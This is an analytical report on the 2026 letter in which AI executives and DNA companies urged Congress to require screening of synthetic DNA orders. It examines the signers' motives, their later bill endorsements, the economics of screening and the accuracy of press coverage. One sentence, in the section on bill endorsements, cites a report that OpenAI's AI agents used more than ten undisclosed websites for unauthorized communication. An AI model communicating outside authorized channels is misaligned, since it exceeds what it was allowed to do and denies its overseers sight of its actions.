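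The timing suggests a coordinated effort to influence Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, notes that the blueprint came out one day after Trump's order and alongside a draft of a bipartisan AI bill, in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders. On June 3, hours before the letter came out, he also met Senator Bernie Sanders, a fierce critic of AI. Gizmodo says these steps seemed designed to make OpenAI and Altman look responsible. They probably were, but a company that wanted only good publicity would not have needed to write nine pages of detailed proposals, including some that it would have to obey itself.

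In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called on governments to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic had already supported binding rules in September 2025, when it endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, before the governor signed it.

### Which companies backed actual bills

The letter endorsed no bill by name, so later endorsements are a useful test of whether the companies meant what their leaders had signed. Anthropic was the first to endorse one, and by June 23 it was supporting AB 1864, the California bill on DNA screening. *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for lawmakers, lists no other frontier developer among the bill's supporters. The list also includes the state's medical association, a nurses' association and two AI safety groups that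 sponsored the bill. The committee received no opposition.

OpenAI endorsed AB 1864 on September 9, eleven weeks after the letter. Lehane announced support for four California bills that day and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. He attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". OpenAI was also under pressure at the time. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the announcement to a Reuters report that the company's AI agents had used more than ten undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication.

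The California Assembly had already given AB 1864 the legislature's final approval on August 20, by 77 votes to none, so OpenAI's support could influence only Governor Gavin Newsom. He might not have signed, because he had vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021, partly over its funding and partly over the risk of a patchwork of state and federal rules. Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), so California has a screening mandate even though Congress has not passed one.

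California's new law may create some of the patchwork that the letter's signers hoped to avoid. It requires providers and makers of benchtop synthesizers that operate or sell in the state to follow the 2024 federal framework, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day. But President Trump had told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework, and the White House replaced it with NSTM-6 five weeks after Newsom signed the law. The law refers only to the 2024 text, and a new federal version can't replace that text unless the legislature agrees. The two standards overlap a good deal, and both will cover sequences of 50 nucleotides or more by October 2027, but a provider that sells to federally funded laboratories in California will have to satisfy both.

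Google DeepMind has given the clearest support for legislation in Congress. AI News reported that its July recommendations included S. 3741, the Senate bill that would make screening compulsory nationwide, and two bills on biological data and research. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), published by Senator Tom Cotton's office in February, listed no AI developer among the bill's supporters. DeepMind's explicit endorsement came within six months of that list, and after the letter. The letter may not have caused the change, but the endorsement is what one would expect if the laboratory's chief meant what he signed.

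On September 15, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company supported three federal bills that would help keep AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons: the SCALE Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. These endorsements, listed in Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026), did not include S. 3741 or its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, the two bills that would provide the specific law Altman had asked Congress for in June. OpenAI had endorsed a state screening bill the week before, so it's unlikely that the company had turned against screening legislation.

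On the same day, OpenAI backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require the largest AI companies, including itself, to have outsiders assess their models. It endorsed only parts of the bill, but this was the first time it had supported a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

There is less public evidence of Microsoft's and Meta's positions. Neither company was listed as a supporter of S. 3741 in February or AB 1864 in June, but those lists would not reflect any later decisions. Microsoft's research on screening software partly makes up for the lack of a listed endorsement, because it addressed a weakness that endorsing a bill could not fix. The best evidence that Meta supports mandatory screening is Wang's signature on the letter.

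## The reasons signers gave and the interests they had

The signers who explained themselves mostly argued that someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence has to get the DNA from somewhere, and that a seller can check the order. DNA companies also had a commercial reason to sign, because a law would make their competitors pay for screening they can now skip. The heads of the AI companies said much less. They probably thought the danger was real, and the request placed almost no burden on their companies. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's chief signed to steer lawmakers away from AI models, but that motive is harder to rule out for the others.

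### What the signers said

Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued that bad actors may have capable models, so a lack of information can't be the only thing stopping them. OpenAI can filter its own chatbot's answers, but not those of a model that someone else has released. The problem is worse for biological design tools, specialized AI programs that propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. Only 3 percent of them had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 tools as high-risk, and eight of those were open-source, so nobody can reliably withdraw them.

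In a statement the day after signing, Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI, described obtaining synthetic DNA as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and an attacker who orders the DNA has to deal with a company that can refuse. Wormuth didn't think screening was enough by itself and wanted several layers of protection, including managed access, which means letting only approved people use the riskiest tools.

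Jason Gammack, chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, called his own industry's present arrangement "largely an honor system", in which responsible companies have agreed on how to behave and can only ask one another to comply. An attacker needs only one careless provider to get around the screening done by all the others. Gammack also worried that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence until it no longer resembled anything in a provider's database. Even after the fix that followed Microsoft's research, screening software missed roughly 3 percent of the problematic sequences in tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026). Gammack therefore wants Congress to require screening and the industry to improve it.

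The organizers talked more about politics. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the letter was a chance to show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA sellers were equally concerned. He called the request "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" and hoped Congress would now pass S. 3741, which the letter does not name.

Dean Ball, a colleague of Wentzel's at FAI, saw urgency because biotechnology was advancing quickly on its own and because he expected a "Mythos moment" in biology soon. He meant a shock like the one when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew attention to AI's ability to break into computer systems. Ball had worked on the government's overdue screening policy while at the White House. He said he didn't know what had happened to that work after he left, and that a law from Congress would be better anyway.

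Other supporters thought that lawmakers hadn't heard of the problem. Joshua Monrad of Sentinel Bio, who signed, said people were astounded to learn that screening wasn't already the law. Will Poff-Webster, a former Senate staffer, recalled that when he raised the biological risks of AI, colleagues were often surprised that AI might be able to do such things. Famous names matter more than new arguments for making lawmakers aware of the problem, because a senator who has never heard of nucleic acid synthesis probably knows who Sam Altman is.

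Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman do not appear to have explained publicly why they signed. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* article is about the chief executives but quotes only Wentzel on the letter's purpose. The executives' reasons therefore have to be inferred from the text they signed, their companies' conduct, and their other statements about AI and biology.

### Why DNA companies want competitors to screen

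Gammack wrote openly that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and that "providers that skip screening may win the order".

In a hypothetical example, two sellers can each make a gene for $90, and each wants to earn $5 on it. Seller A spends an average of $5 screening each order, so it charges $100. Seller B doesn't screen and charges $95. A laboratory that sees no difference between the two products will buy from B.

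Seller A could keep its price and lose that customer, or match B's price and earn nothing. It could also stop screening, charge $95 like its rival, and make $5 again. Dropping the checks is the most profitable choice for A, but it leaves nobody checking orders. This can happen even if neither company wants it, as long as each responds to the other's price.

| Situation | Seller A's cost and price | Seller B's cost and price | Who wins a customer that cares only about price |
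|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $95, charges $100 | $90, charges $95 | B |
| A law with audits | $95, charges $100 | $95, charges $100 | Either |
| A law without audits, where B runs a token $1 check | $95, charges $100 | $91, charges $96 | B |

Screening costs A the same under a mandate, but B loses its advantage, so A can include the cost in its price without losing the sale. The customer pays $5 more than B used to charge. The last row shows why Gammack insists on audits and penalties. If nobody tests the quality of screening, the company with the weakest checks still has the lowest price.

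A careful company can also lose more on a single suspicious order than the average cost suggests. If an order matches a dangerous sequence, A may spend days asking for documents and then refuse to fill it, while B ships at once and collects the full price. Without a law, a careful company is most likely to lose the sales that matter most for safety.

In practice, customers care about quality and speed as well as price, and experts estimate that only about 20 percent of orders go unscreened, so most orders already go to companies that pay to screen (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026, *Competitive Compliance*). Nearly all the providers and scientists that Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Companies don't know whether they are spending too much compared with their competitors, and scientists don't know which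 sellers will flag an order or what documents they will ask for. A clear federal standard would help with this even if every company already screened.

Responsible providers would also gain an advantage over cheap foreign sellers. Several researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies were sending more of their low-cost bulk orders to China. Franz presents a mandate that covers foreign sellers as a benefit to American industry, since any seller that refused to screen would lose the business. The providers therefore have an interest beyond fairness, because some would probably win customers.

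DNA companies also have their reputations to protect. Industry representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near miss could be devastating if the public thought a DNA company had contributed to it. Customers and politicians might not distinguish between the company that shipped the order and the ones that would have refused it. Franz adds that misuse could lead to much harsher regulation. A provider that already screens therefore has good reason to prefer a moderate law now to a severe one after a disaster.

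### Could the law protect large DNA companies from new ones?

A mandate would cost established providers little extra, so their support for one raises suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

Hovde and colleagues are largely unpersuaded that required screening would protect large DNA makers from new competitors. About four companies control much of the bulk market: Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Their main protection against newcomers is the efficiency of making DNA on a huge scale, and screening adds little to that protection. Dozens of smaller companies compete by making long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the total cost. Regulators could also let a young company document the close contact it already has with its few customers.

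These replies are fairly convincing, although they come from supporters of a mandate and weaken another of the supporters' arguments. If screening costs so little that a newcomer would hardly notice it, a rival that skips it doesn't save much either. The two claims are easiest to reconcile in the bulk market, where a small price difference can decide a large order, and for suspicious orders, where the careful company loses the whole sale.

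The list of signers is also some evidence against capture. Three executives signed from Ansa, a small company that is not among the four that dominate bulk production. They would have been less likely to sign if they expected the law to entrench their biggest competitors. But capture would most hurt companies that don't exist yet, and those companies could not have signed.

Kevin Flyangolts, the founder of Aclid, has the clearest commercial interest of the signers, though he may well believe everything in the letter. Congress would be requiring DNA companies to screen, and Hovde and colleagues expect a mandate to increase demand for screening tools. They name Aclid as one of three established organizations that sell them.

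### Four explanations for the AI companies' agreement

AI companies don't sell DNA, so they have no such direct stake. At least four explanations could account for why their leaders signed, and we would expect different things under each.

| Explanation | What has to be true | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief in the danger | The executives think AI may soon help unskilled people make biological weapons, and that controls on their own models won't be enough | Similar warnings before the letter, spending on safeguards, and support for other protections |
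| Low cost | DNA companies would bear the duty, and no AI company would gain on another | Easy agreement on DNA, more disagreement over rules for AI, and little effort after signing |
| Deflection | The executives expect regulation and hope that a law on DNA will reduce the pressure for rules on models | Support for screening along with silence about, or opposition to, binding rules for AI developers |
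| Careful drafting | The organizers left out whatever would have divided the people they wanted | Signers who disagree about AI elsewhere, and a text that avoids the disputed questions |

### Belief in the danger

The AI companies were worried about this well before the letter. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high-risk" level for biology in its own safety rules (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI feared that without extra protections its models would soon help people with limited scientific knowledge create biological weapons, which is almost the same fear the signers described a year later. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already added safeguards that cost them money and annoyed some legitimate customers.

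A week after the letter, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but not how the risk would arise or how best to test for it. The company therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety work, and held back from stricter ones. By June 2026 he thought it was time for binding rules. He was most certain about cyberattacks, and wrote only that "biological risks may soon follow". The signers' wording, "a real possibility", is about as cautious. An executive exaggerating to get attention would probably have made a stronger claim in his own essay.

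Skeptics answer that a warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that the company was using frightening scenarios as marketing. That is a fair reason to discount warnings, but a less persuasive reason to discount the safeguards, because a company that wanted only publicity could have given the warning without paying for safeguards.

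A company could also pay for safeguards out of self-interest, since an attack planned with its chatbot's help would be ruinous for it. But its executives would have this motive only if they believed such an attack was possible and would be terrible, even if they thought it unlikely. The possibility is easy to accept even though the laboratory trials had mixed results.

Belief in the danger doesn't by itself explain why the executives chose DNA screening over, say, better hospitals or a stockpile of vaccines. The closest thing to an explanation from one of the companies is the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay. Its second part recommends ways to make a biological attack harder to carry out "wherever the capability originates". A check on DNA orders works the same way whether the attacker got help from Claude, a rival's model or a textbook. Barak also makes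 this argument, and it gives a company that takes the danger seriously a good reason to want screening in addition to its own filters.

### The low cost of signing

The requested law would place duties on DNA companies, so it would not change the competition among AI developers. By contrast, a rule on how to test models might favor the company with the largest safety team, and a rule against releasing models for download would hurt Meta more than Anthropic.

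The executives' later proposals show how much harder it was to agree on rules for themselves. Within about five weeks Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted independent testing before release, and all three mentioned biological weapons. They disagreed on who should have the last word:

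- Amodei compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. A federal agency could block a dangerous model.
- Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. Reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
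- Altman's example was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. An international forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply.

The three would have had to settle these large differences to sign the same detailed text on model regulation, but none of the differences concerned DNA screening.

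The executives had little to lose by signing, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to. A chief executive could sign a harmless letter every week, so they must also have had a reason to sign this one, such as belief in the danger, a wish to look responsible, or a personal request from someone they trusted.

After the letter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed screening bills. If the signers had joined only because it required no sacrifice, we would expect them to have lost interest afterward. Endorsing a bill also requires little sacrifice, so the endorsements don't prove deep commitment, but they are more than an indifferent company would need to give.

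### Whether the companies wanted to deflect regulation

At first sight, the letter fits this explanation, because an executive could sign it and be seen doing something about biological weapons without accepting any new duties.

No well-known critic seems to have made this charge against the DNA letter, but critics have said similar things about other proposals. In July 2026 more than a thousand people in the AI industry, including chief executives, asked Washington for a way to slow AI development. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, doubted their good faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics said that big laboratories ask for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

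Neither objection works well against the DNA letter. Altman can't screen the orders at Twist or GenScript, so he was not asking the government to do something he could have done himself. A DNA screening law would impose no new costs on a startup building a chatbot, so it would not protect OpenAI from that competitor.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a point that is more troubling for the companies. "We're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams. He was discussing Anthropic's efforts to stop users from making biological weapons, not the letter, but his objection is the same as Gammack's complaint about the honor system. If voluntary checks are too weak for companies that sell DNA, the executives need to explain why such checks should be enough for AI companies, whose products give advice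 about DNA.

Amodei accepts that they aren't good enough. His essay calls for the government to require outside testing of powerful models for four risks, including biological weapons, and to have the power to block models that fail. Anthropic's framework would apply these duties to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which includes Anthropic but not small startups. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, recommends both gene synthesis screening and the power to block models. The company must have been preparing the plan when Amodei signed the letter a week earlier, so the plan is unlikely to have been a response to criticism.

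Amodei's essay also gives reason to doubt that he was trying to move the burden from AI to biology. He says that for technologies that AI will speed up, such as medicine, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing a danger, but he wants stricter rules for AI itself. An executive trying to shift the burden to biology would have argued the reverse. His support for compulsory DNA screening is an exception to his general view of regulation in biology, which makes it more likely that he thinks this risk is serious.

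In its framework, Anthropic offers governments several ways to enforce the rules and says they could begin with a lighter one, so the plan is less strict than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Still, Anthropic would not have published draft regulation if it hoped to avoid being regulated.

The evidence is weaker for the other companies. OpenAI had proposed compulsory testing the day before the letter, but without giving the government power to stop a release. Hassabis wants to start with voluntary reviews. He and OpenAI's signer were therefore asking Congress to put firmer and faster obligations on DNA sellers than on their own companies. Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal, which is some evidence of Microsoft's attitude, but Suleyman's own reasons remain unknown. Deflection is most plausible for Meta. According to The Next Web, Mark Zuckerberg told the *New York Times* that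 tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", while Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had signed a letter asking for tight control of DNA. But Wang signed for himself and may not share Zuckerberg's view.

A general reply to the charge of deflection is that supporting one rule doesn't exclude supporting another. Harvard's Belfer Center lists the missing federal rules for powerful models and the missing rules for private DNA sellers as separate gaps. Screening can't stop someone who uses AI to plan an attack that needs no synthetic DNA, and people could avoid rules for American models by using a model downloaded from elsewhere. Wormuth's layers of protection follow from the same reasoning.

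This reply shows that the two kinds of rule are compatible, but a cynic could answer that Congress has limited time, and that a lawmaker who had voted for DNA screening might feel that the problem of AI and biological weapons was dealt with. There is no sign that this happened. Congress hadn't passed a screening mandate by mid-November, so lawmakers had no new law to make them complacent. If the executives had hoped that the letter would keep the government away from their models, it didn't. The Trump administration intervened twice that summer, starting within weeks of the letter, to restrict or delay access to new AI models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

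A milder version of the charge is still plausible. The companies may accept that regulation is coming and want to shape it, and supporting a sensible law on another industry helps them look like trustworthy advisers. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and staff to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. The letter could help the companies influence regulation even if every signer was sincere.

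### A text that opponents could sign

The organizers, FAI and the Institute for Progress, wanted a broad list of signers. Wentzel said the purpose was to show lawmakers that different groups were aligned. That required signatures from people who don't usually agree. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the organizers described the subject as a rare source of agreement among libertarians, progressives, researchers and rival executives. GEN introduced the letter as "both pro-AI and pro-safety".

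The text suits that purpose because it includes no forecast of when AI will become dangerous, no comparison of open and closed models, and no opinion on how governments should regulate AI. Signers who doubted that AI adds much to the danger could still sign because of the people who already have the skills to assemble a pandemic virus from scratch. Kevin Esvelt puts their number at about 30,000, according to Hovde and colleagues, though any such estimate is rough.

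Careful wording probably mattered more to some signers than to others. Sayash Kapoor and Nathan Lambert might have refused to sign a letter that called for limits on models or predicted superintelligence. Amodei would probably have signed a much stronger letter. Altman and Hassabis had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023, so mild language about biological weapons was not what persuaded them. It mattered more to the chief executives that the letter included no detailed rules for AI companies, because they disagreed about such rules.

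Even the skeptics had to think screening was worth having, because tactful wording alone could not have brought together people who disagree about AI. The letter made a definite request, and plenty of vaguer statements fail to attract signatures because nobody cares about them. Ben Brooks, who signed, described the issue as "important and tractable" in the Berkman Klein Center's notice.

The organizers have not published earlier drafts, so it isn't clear whether they considered adding duties for AI developers. If they drafted such duties and dropped them at a company's request, deflection would look like a much more likely motive. If the subject never came up, the omission would reflect only the organizers' wish for a short letter about DNA.

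### Which explanations fit together

Three compatible explanations together account for more than any one does alone: the executives had reason to worry about biological weapons, the proposed law gave them no reason to object, and the organizers avoided the questions that would have divided them. A plan to deflect attention from AI models and spare them binding rules is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposals. The signers may also have wanted influence over future rules, which would be compatible with everything else.

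The letter alone doesn't show how much the signers' belief mattered compared with how little signing required of them. An executive who feared an AI-assisted pandemic would have signed it, and so would one who was only slightly concerned and saw no disadvantage. Only a request that required a real sacrifice could distinguish between them. If the organizers had asked the same people to support DNA screening together with compulsory testing of AI models, those who signed would have revealed more about their priorities. The closest available evidence is the safeguards that the companies paid for in 2025, which suggest genuine concern, though they also protected the companies from blame.

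The mix of motives probably also differs between companies. Amodei has asked for the strictest rules on his own company, so concern about the danger explains his signature better than it explains the others'. Altman and Hassabis have also warned about biological misuse, but they have proposed gentler rules for AI, so a wish to influence regulation may have played a larger part in their decisions to sign. Suleyman and Wang have said too little publicly for anyone to tell which motive mattered most.

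## How the press reported the agreement

The signers asked Congress to regulate the sale of DNA, but most headlines about their letter were about AI. The articles were usually more accurate. Nearly all the writers made clear that the new rules would apply to DNA orders, although only one reported the signers' admission that the evidence about current threats was "genuinely mixed".

This comparison uses a small, hand-picked sample of twelve articles, so the counts can't be generalized to the press as a whole. The articles are also not independent of one another. The *Wall Street Journal* had the story first. Ben Brooks, who signed the letter, said in the Berkman Klein Center's notice that the newspaper "ran an exclusive", which usually means that someone offered it the story before other outlets.

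Other outlets then drew on the early reports. Quartz credits the *Journal* for the objections to mandatory screening. *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026), on the technology site SlashGear, links to *Fortune*. Taiwan's TechNews published *AI 生物安全威脅引發業界共識* (2026) at a page address that repeats The Verge's English headline word for word. One reporter's choice of emphasis could therefore spread to several outlets.

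### Rivals who set their grievances aside

Several outlets led with the surprise that competitors had signed the same text. In The Verge's *AI leaders call for tougher protections against AI-aided bioweapons*, Robert Hart wrote that the industry's biggest rivals had put their "many, many grievances aside", under a subheading that begins "AI industry rivals rarely agree". *Fortune* wrote in its headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that the chief executives had "set aside their rivalry", and Gizmodo wrote that Altman and Amodei "Agree for Once". Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* describes Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as rivals "at odds on numerous issues".

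Reporters had good reason to call Altman and Amodei rivals, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been in disputes earlier that year. But reports that the two agreed "for once" were wrong, because both had signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023.

The word "rare" came from the letter. Its last paragraph calls the document "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds" and asks policymakers to respond with "decisive action". Gizmodo and two other outlets in the sample quoted the "rare moment" phrase, and Quartz paraphrased it. Reporters could have noticed the rivalry on their own, so the letter probably didn't give them the idea, but it gave them a quotation to support it.

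The organizers also promoted this description outside the letter. In the trade magazine GEN, the introduction to the reprinted letter calls screening "a rare point of consensus". In a note at the end of a copy of GEN's first version, the writer identifies herself as Carrie Hutcheson of the Glen Echo Group in Washington, "a media consultant working with the two organizations" behind the letter. GEN's page now names the two organizers instead and doesn't mention the consultant. The introduction is therefore better evidence of how the organizers wanted people to see the letter than of how an independent editor saw it.

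The Institute for Progress, one of the organizers, used nearly the same words on its website, writing of "a rare moment of consensus" among technology executives and life scientists. The organizers had described the letter similarly to the *Journal*, and Wentzel's remarks to *Fortune* show that they wanted Congress to hear the same message.

Reporters changed what the phrase meant. In the letter, "stakeholders" means everyone on the list. Gizmodo put the quotation straight after a sentence about how little Altman and Amodei agree on, so it seems to refer to the two of them. Quartz stayed closer to the original by calling the consensus "cross-industry". Quiroz-Gutierrez also looked beyond the AI companies, noting that Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies had signed and that "at least part of the industry welcomes the regulation".

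The DNA sellers were asking for rules on themselves, which was arguably better news than a truce between AI executives. Christine Wormuth of NTI, who runs neither an AI company nor a DNA seller, wrote that she had signed because screening was "a practical, effective solution to reduce growing risks". She did not give the rivalry as a reason.

By July, reports of rare agreement had moved further from what the letter's signers agreed on. On July 24 Axios wrote of "the rare agreement among AI experts" that advanced models could help someone create a deadly pathogen before defenses were ready. The signers had agreed about a law rather than this danger, and some of them may think the danger from AI is small.

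### AI that makes bioweapons easy

The second half of *Fortune*'s headline says the executives warned Congress that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". They had written only that there was "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode", so the headline presented a possible future threat as a current one.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted the letter's sentence accurately in the article. He also cited a *New York Times* report that publicly available models could provide information on making and spreading biological weapons, so the headline had some support from outside the letter. But *Fortune* attributed the headline's warning to the executives, who hadn't made it.

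A week later, on June 12, SlashGear exaggerated the claim further, with a headline that had tech leaders saying "AI-Created Bioweapons" are getting too easy to make. The signers had not mentioned any weapon created by AI. Williams links to *Fortune* and lists executives from the same three companies as its headline, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the wording came from there. He leaves out Google DeepMind, although Hassabis is the first name on the list of signers. According to the page's data, someone else approved the headline, so Williams may not be responsible for the exaggeration.

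*The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, from the Canadian investor site The Deep Dive, could leave readers with different impressions depending on where they stopped. The full headline ends with "About AI Creating Bioweapons", and the first sentence says that AI "is eroding" the knowledge barriers. Four paragraphs later, the writer explains that the letter "stops short of claiming an immediate threat" and quotes the words "genuinely mixed", which no other article in the sample quotes.

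The omitted point was the signers' main concession. Reporting it might have made the letter more credible to readers who knew the laboratory results. Without it, readers who didn't know those results would have thought the question was settled.

The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, goes beyond the letter, which compares AI models with trained virologists on questions about laboratory procedures and does not mention coaching amateurs. Other research supports the headline for written tasks, but much less for hands-on laboratory work, which "coach" suggests.

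Some headlines misidentified the problem. The signers wanted to close a gap in the rules for selling DNA, but Euronews blamed gaps in AI safety in its headline, *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). The summary under the headline is accurate and begins with the fact that synthetic DNA can be used for vaccines or weapons. Euronews published the story in 12 languages and also blamed flaws in AI in its French and German headlines.

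### A gap in the sale of DNA

A few outlets put the request first. Quartz opens by saying that the signers want Congress "to require mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders". Yellow puts the request in the headline of *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, And Microsoft CEOs Ask Congress* (2026), which ends with "To Mandate Synthetic DNA Screening". A Taiwanese headline, in translation, says that a biosecurity threat from AI has produced an industry consensus, and that AI giants have made a rare request for Congress to require checks on the synthetic DNA supply chain.

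The Verge combined this account with the one about rivals. Hart's second sentence says tech leaders are asking Congress to close "what they say is an alarming biosecurity gap" that could help start a global pandemic. The letter is calmer and does not use the words "alarming", "gap" or "pandemic". Hart may have been paraphrasing freely or drawing on what signers said elsewhere. He was right about the substance, and he said plainly that companies selling DNA and RNA would have to screen purchases.

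Gizmodo went furthest in separating the letter's request from the worry about AI. "The central thrust of the letter actually has nothing to do with AI," it wrote, adding that the technology's rapid progress "just adds urgency". This is right about the request, which the signers themselves separate from any view of AI, but it slightly understates AI's role in the rest of the letter. AI takes up one of the letter's longest paragraphs and supplies most of the argument for acting this session.

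The remark is an odd fit with Gizmodo's own headline, in which Altman and Amodei sign a letter "Against AI-Assisted Bioweapons". The writer understood the letter well but still had to present it as a story about two famous AI executives, because famous names attract readers, as they do lawmakers.

The same split appears in a database entry from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that monitors news about harm from AI. *AI Industry Leaders Urge US Congress to Regulate Synthetic DNA* (OECD, 2026), whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, describes the request more accurately than most news headlines did. The OECD nevertheless classifies the letter as an AI hazard, on the grounds that someone could use AI to make a weapon. That classification fits the database's purpose, but readers would find a proposal about the DNA trade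 listed as an event in the history of AI risk.

### Headlines and articles compared

One more headline belongs with these: MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*.

| Article | Whom the headline names | Rivalry or rare agreement in the headline? | DNA in the headline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | "AI executives" | Yes | No |
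| The Verge | "AI leaders" | Only in the line below it | No |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune* | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and "Microsoft" | Yes | No |
| Gizmodo | Altman and Amodei | Yes | No |
| Euronews | "Tech giants" | No | No |
| The Decoder | "Top tech leaders" | No | Yes |
| The Deep Dive | The chief executives behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | No | No |
| Williams, SlashGear | "Tech leaders" | No | No |
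| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and "Microsoft" | No | No |
| TechNews | AI technology giants | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, "Google" and "Microsoft" | No | Yes |

Eight of the eleven headlines leave out DNA. None mentions a DNA manufacturer, a biologist or a former official, although these groups make up most of the signers.

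The articles did much better on what the law would require. The next table covers seven of them, including Quartz.

| Article | Does rivalry lead the story? | Does it say that DNA sellers would have the duty? | Does it report the "genuinely mixed" caveat? | Does it mention the Senate bill or opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune* | Yes | Yes | No | The bill |
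| Gizmodo | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| Quartz | No | Yes | No | Opponents, and unnamed bills |
| The Decoder | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| The Deep Dive | No | Implies it | Yes | The bill |
| Williams, SlashGear | No | Yes | Says only that opinions differ on how fast the danger is growing | The bill |

Semafor's article is the exception, as it never mentions DNA or screening. It says the three executives "jointly called for laws to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons". Its last paragraph is about President Trump's order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for inspection. A reader of the article would reasonably conclude that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman wanted laws on AI models.

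Only Quartz reported any objections to mandatory screening, and it took them from the *Journal* without naming an opponent. *Fortune* printed Wentzel's description of the request as "noncontroversial" without including an opposing view. Reporters may have struggled to find a critic, since a committee analysis that same month listed no opposition to California's screening bill. But the questions about cost to small companies and how to define a dangerous sequence were already old, and any of the writers could have raised them without finding a new opponent.

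### Mistakes about people, science and law

The most common factual error concerns Microsoft. Headlines in *Fortune*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Yellow all list the chief executive of "Microsoft" as a participant, but Suleyman runs only the Microsoft AI division. Yellow's headline makes the same mistake about Google. *Fortune* and Yellow both give the correct titles in the first lines of their articles, so the writers evidently knew the difference. Dropping one word from each name gives readers the impression that the heads of two of the world's largest companies had backed the request.

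*Fortune*'s article also omits Hassabis. It first describes the letter as urging "the government to screen" sales of dangerous materials, but in the next paragraph Quiroz-Gutierrez correctly explains that the companies would do the screening.

The Decoder calls Martin Hellman a Nobel laureate, but he won the Turing Award, according to FAI's list of signatories. The same sentence names Hassabis without mentioning that he does have a Nobel Prize. The Decoder makes a more consequential mistake later, when it says the signers stress that screening is one of the "most effective" biosecurity measures. They called it one of the "best understood and least disruptive". A measure can be well understood without being especially effective, and the signers did not compare screening's effectiveness with that of other measures.

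According to Quartz, the letter claims that AI systems can now "match" virologists with doctorates on technical laboratory questions. The letter says "outperform", which is what the published virology test found. This error weakened the claim, unlike most of the others in the sample. Semafor broadened the claim from questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields to "many biotech questions".

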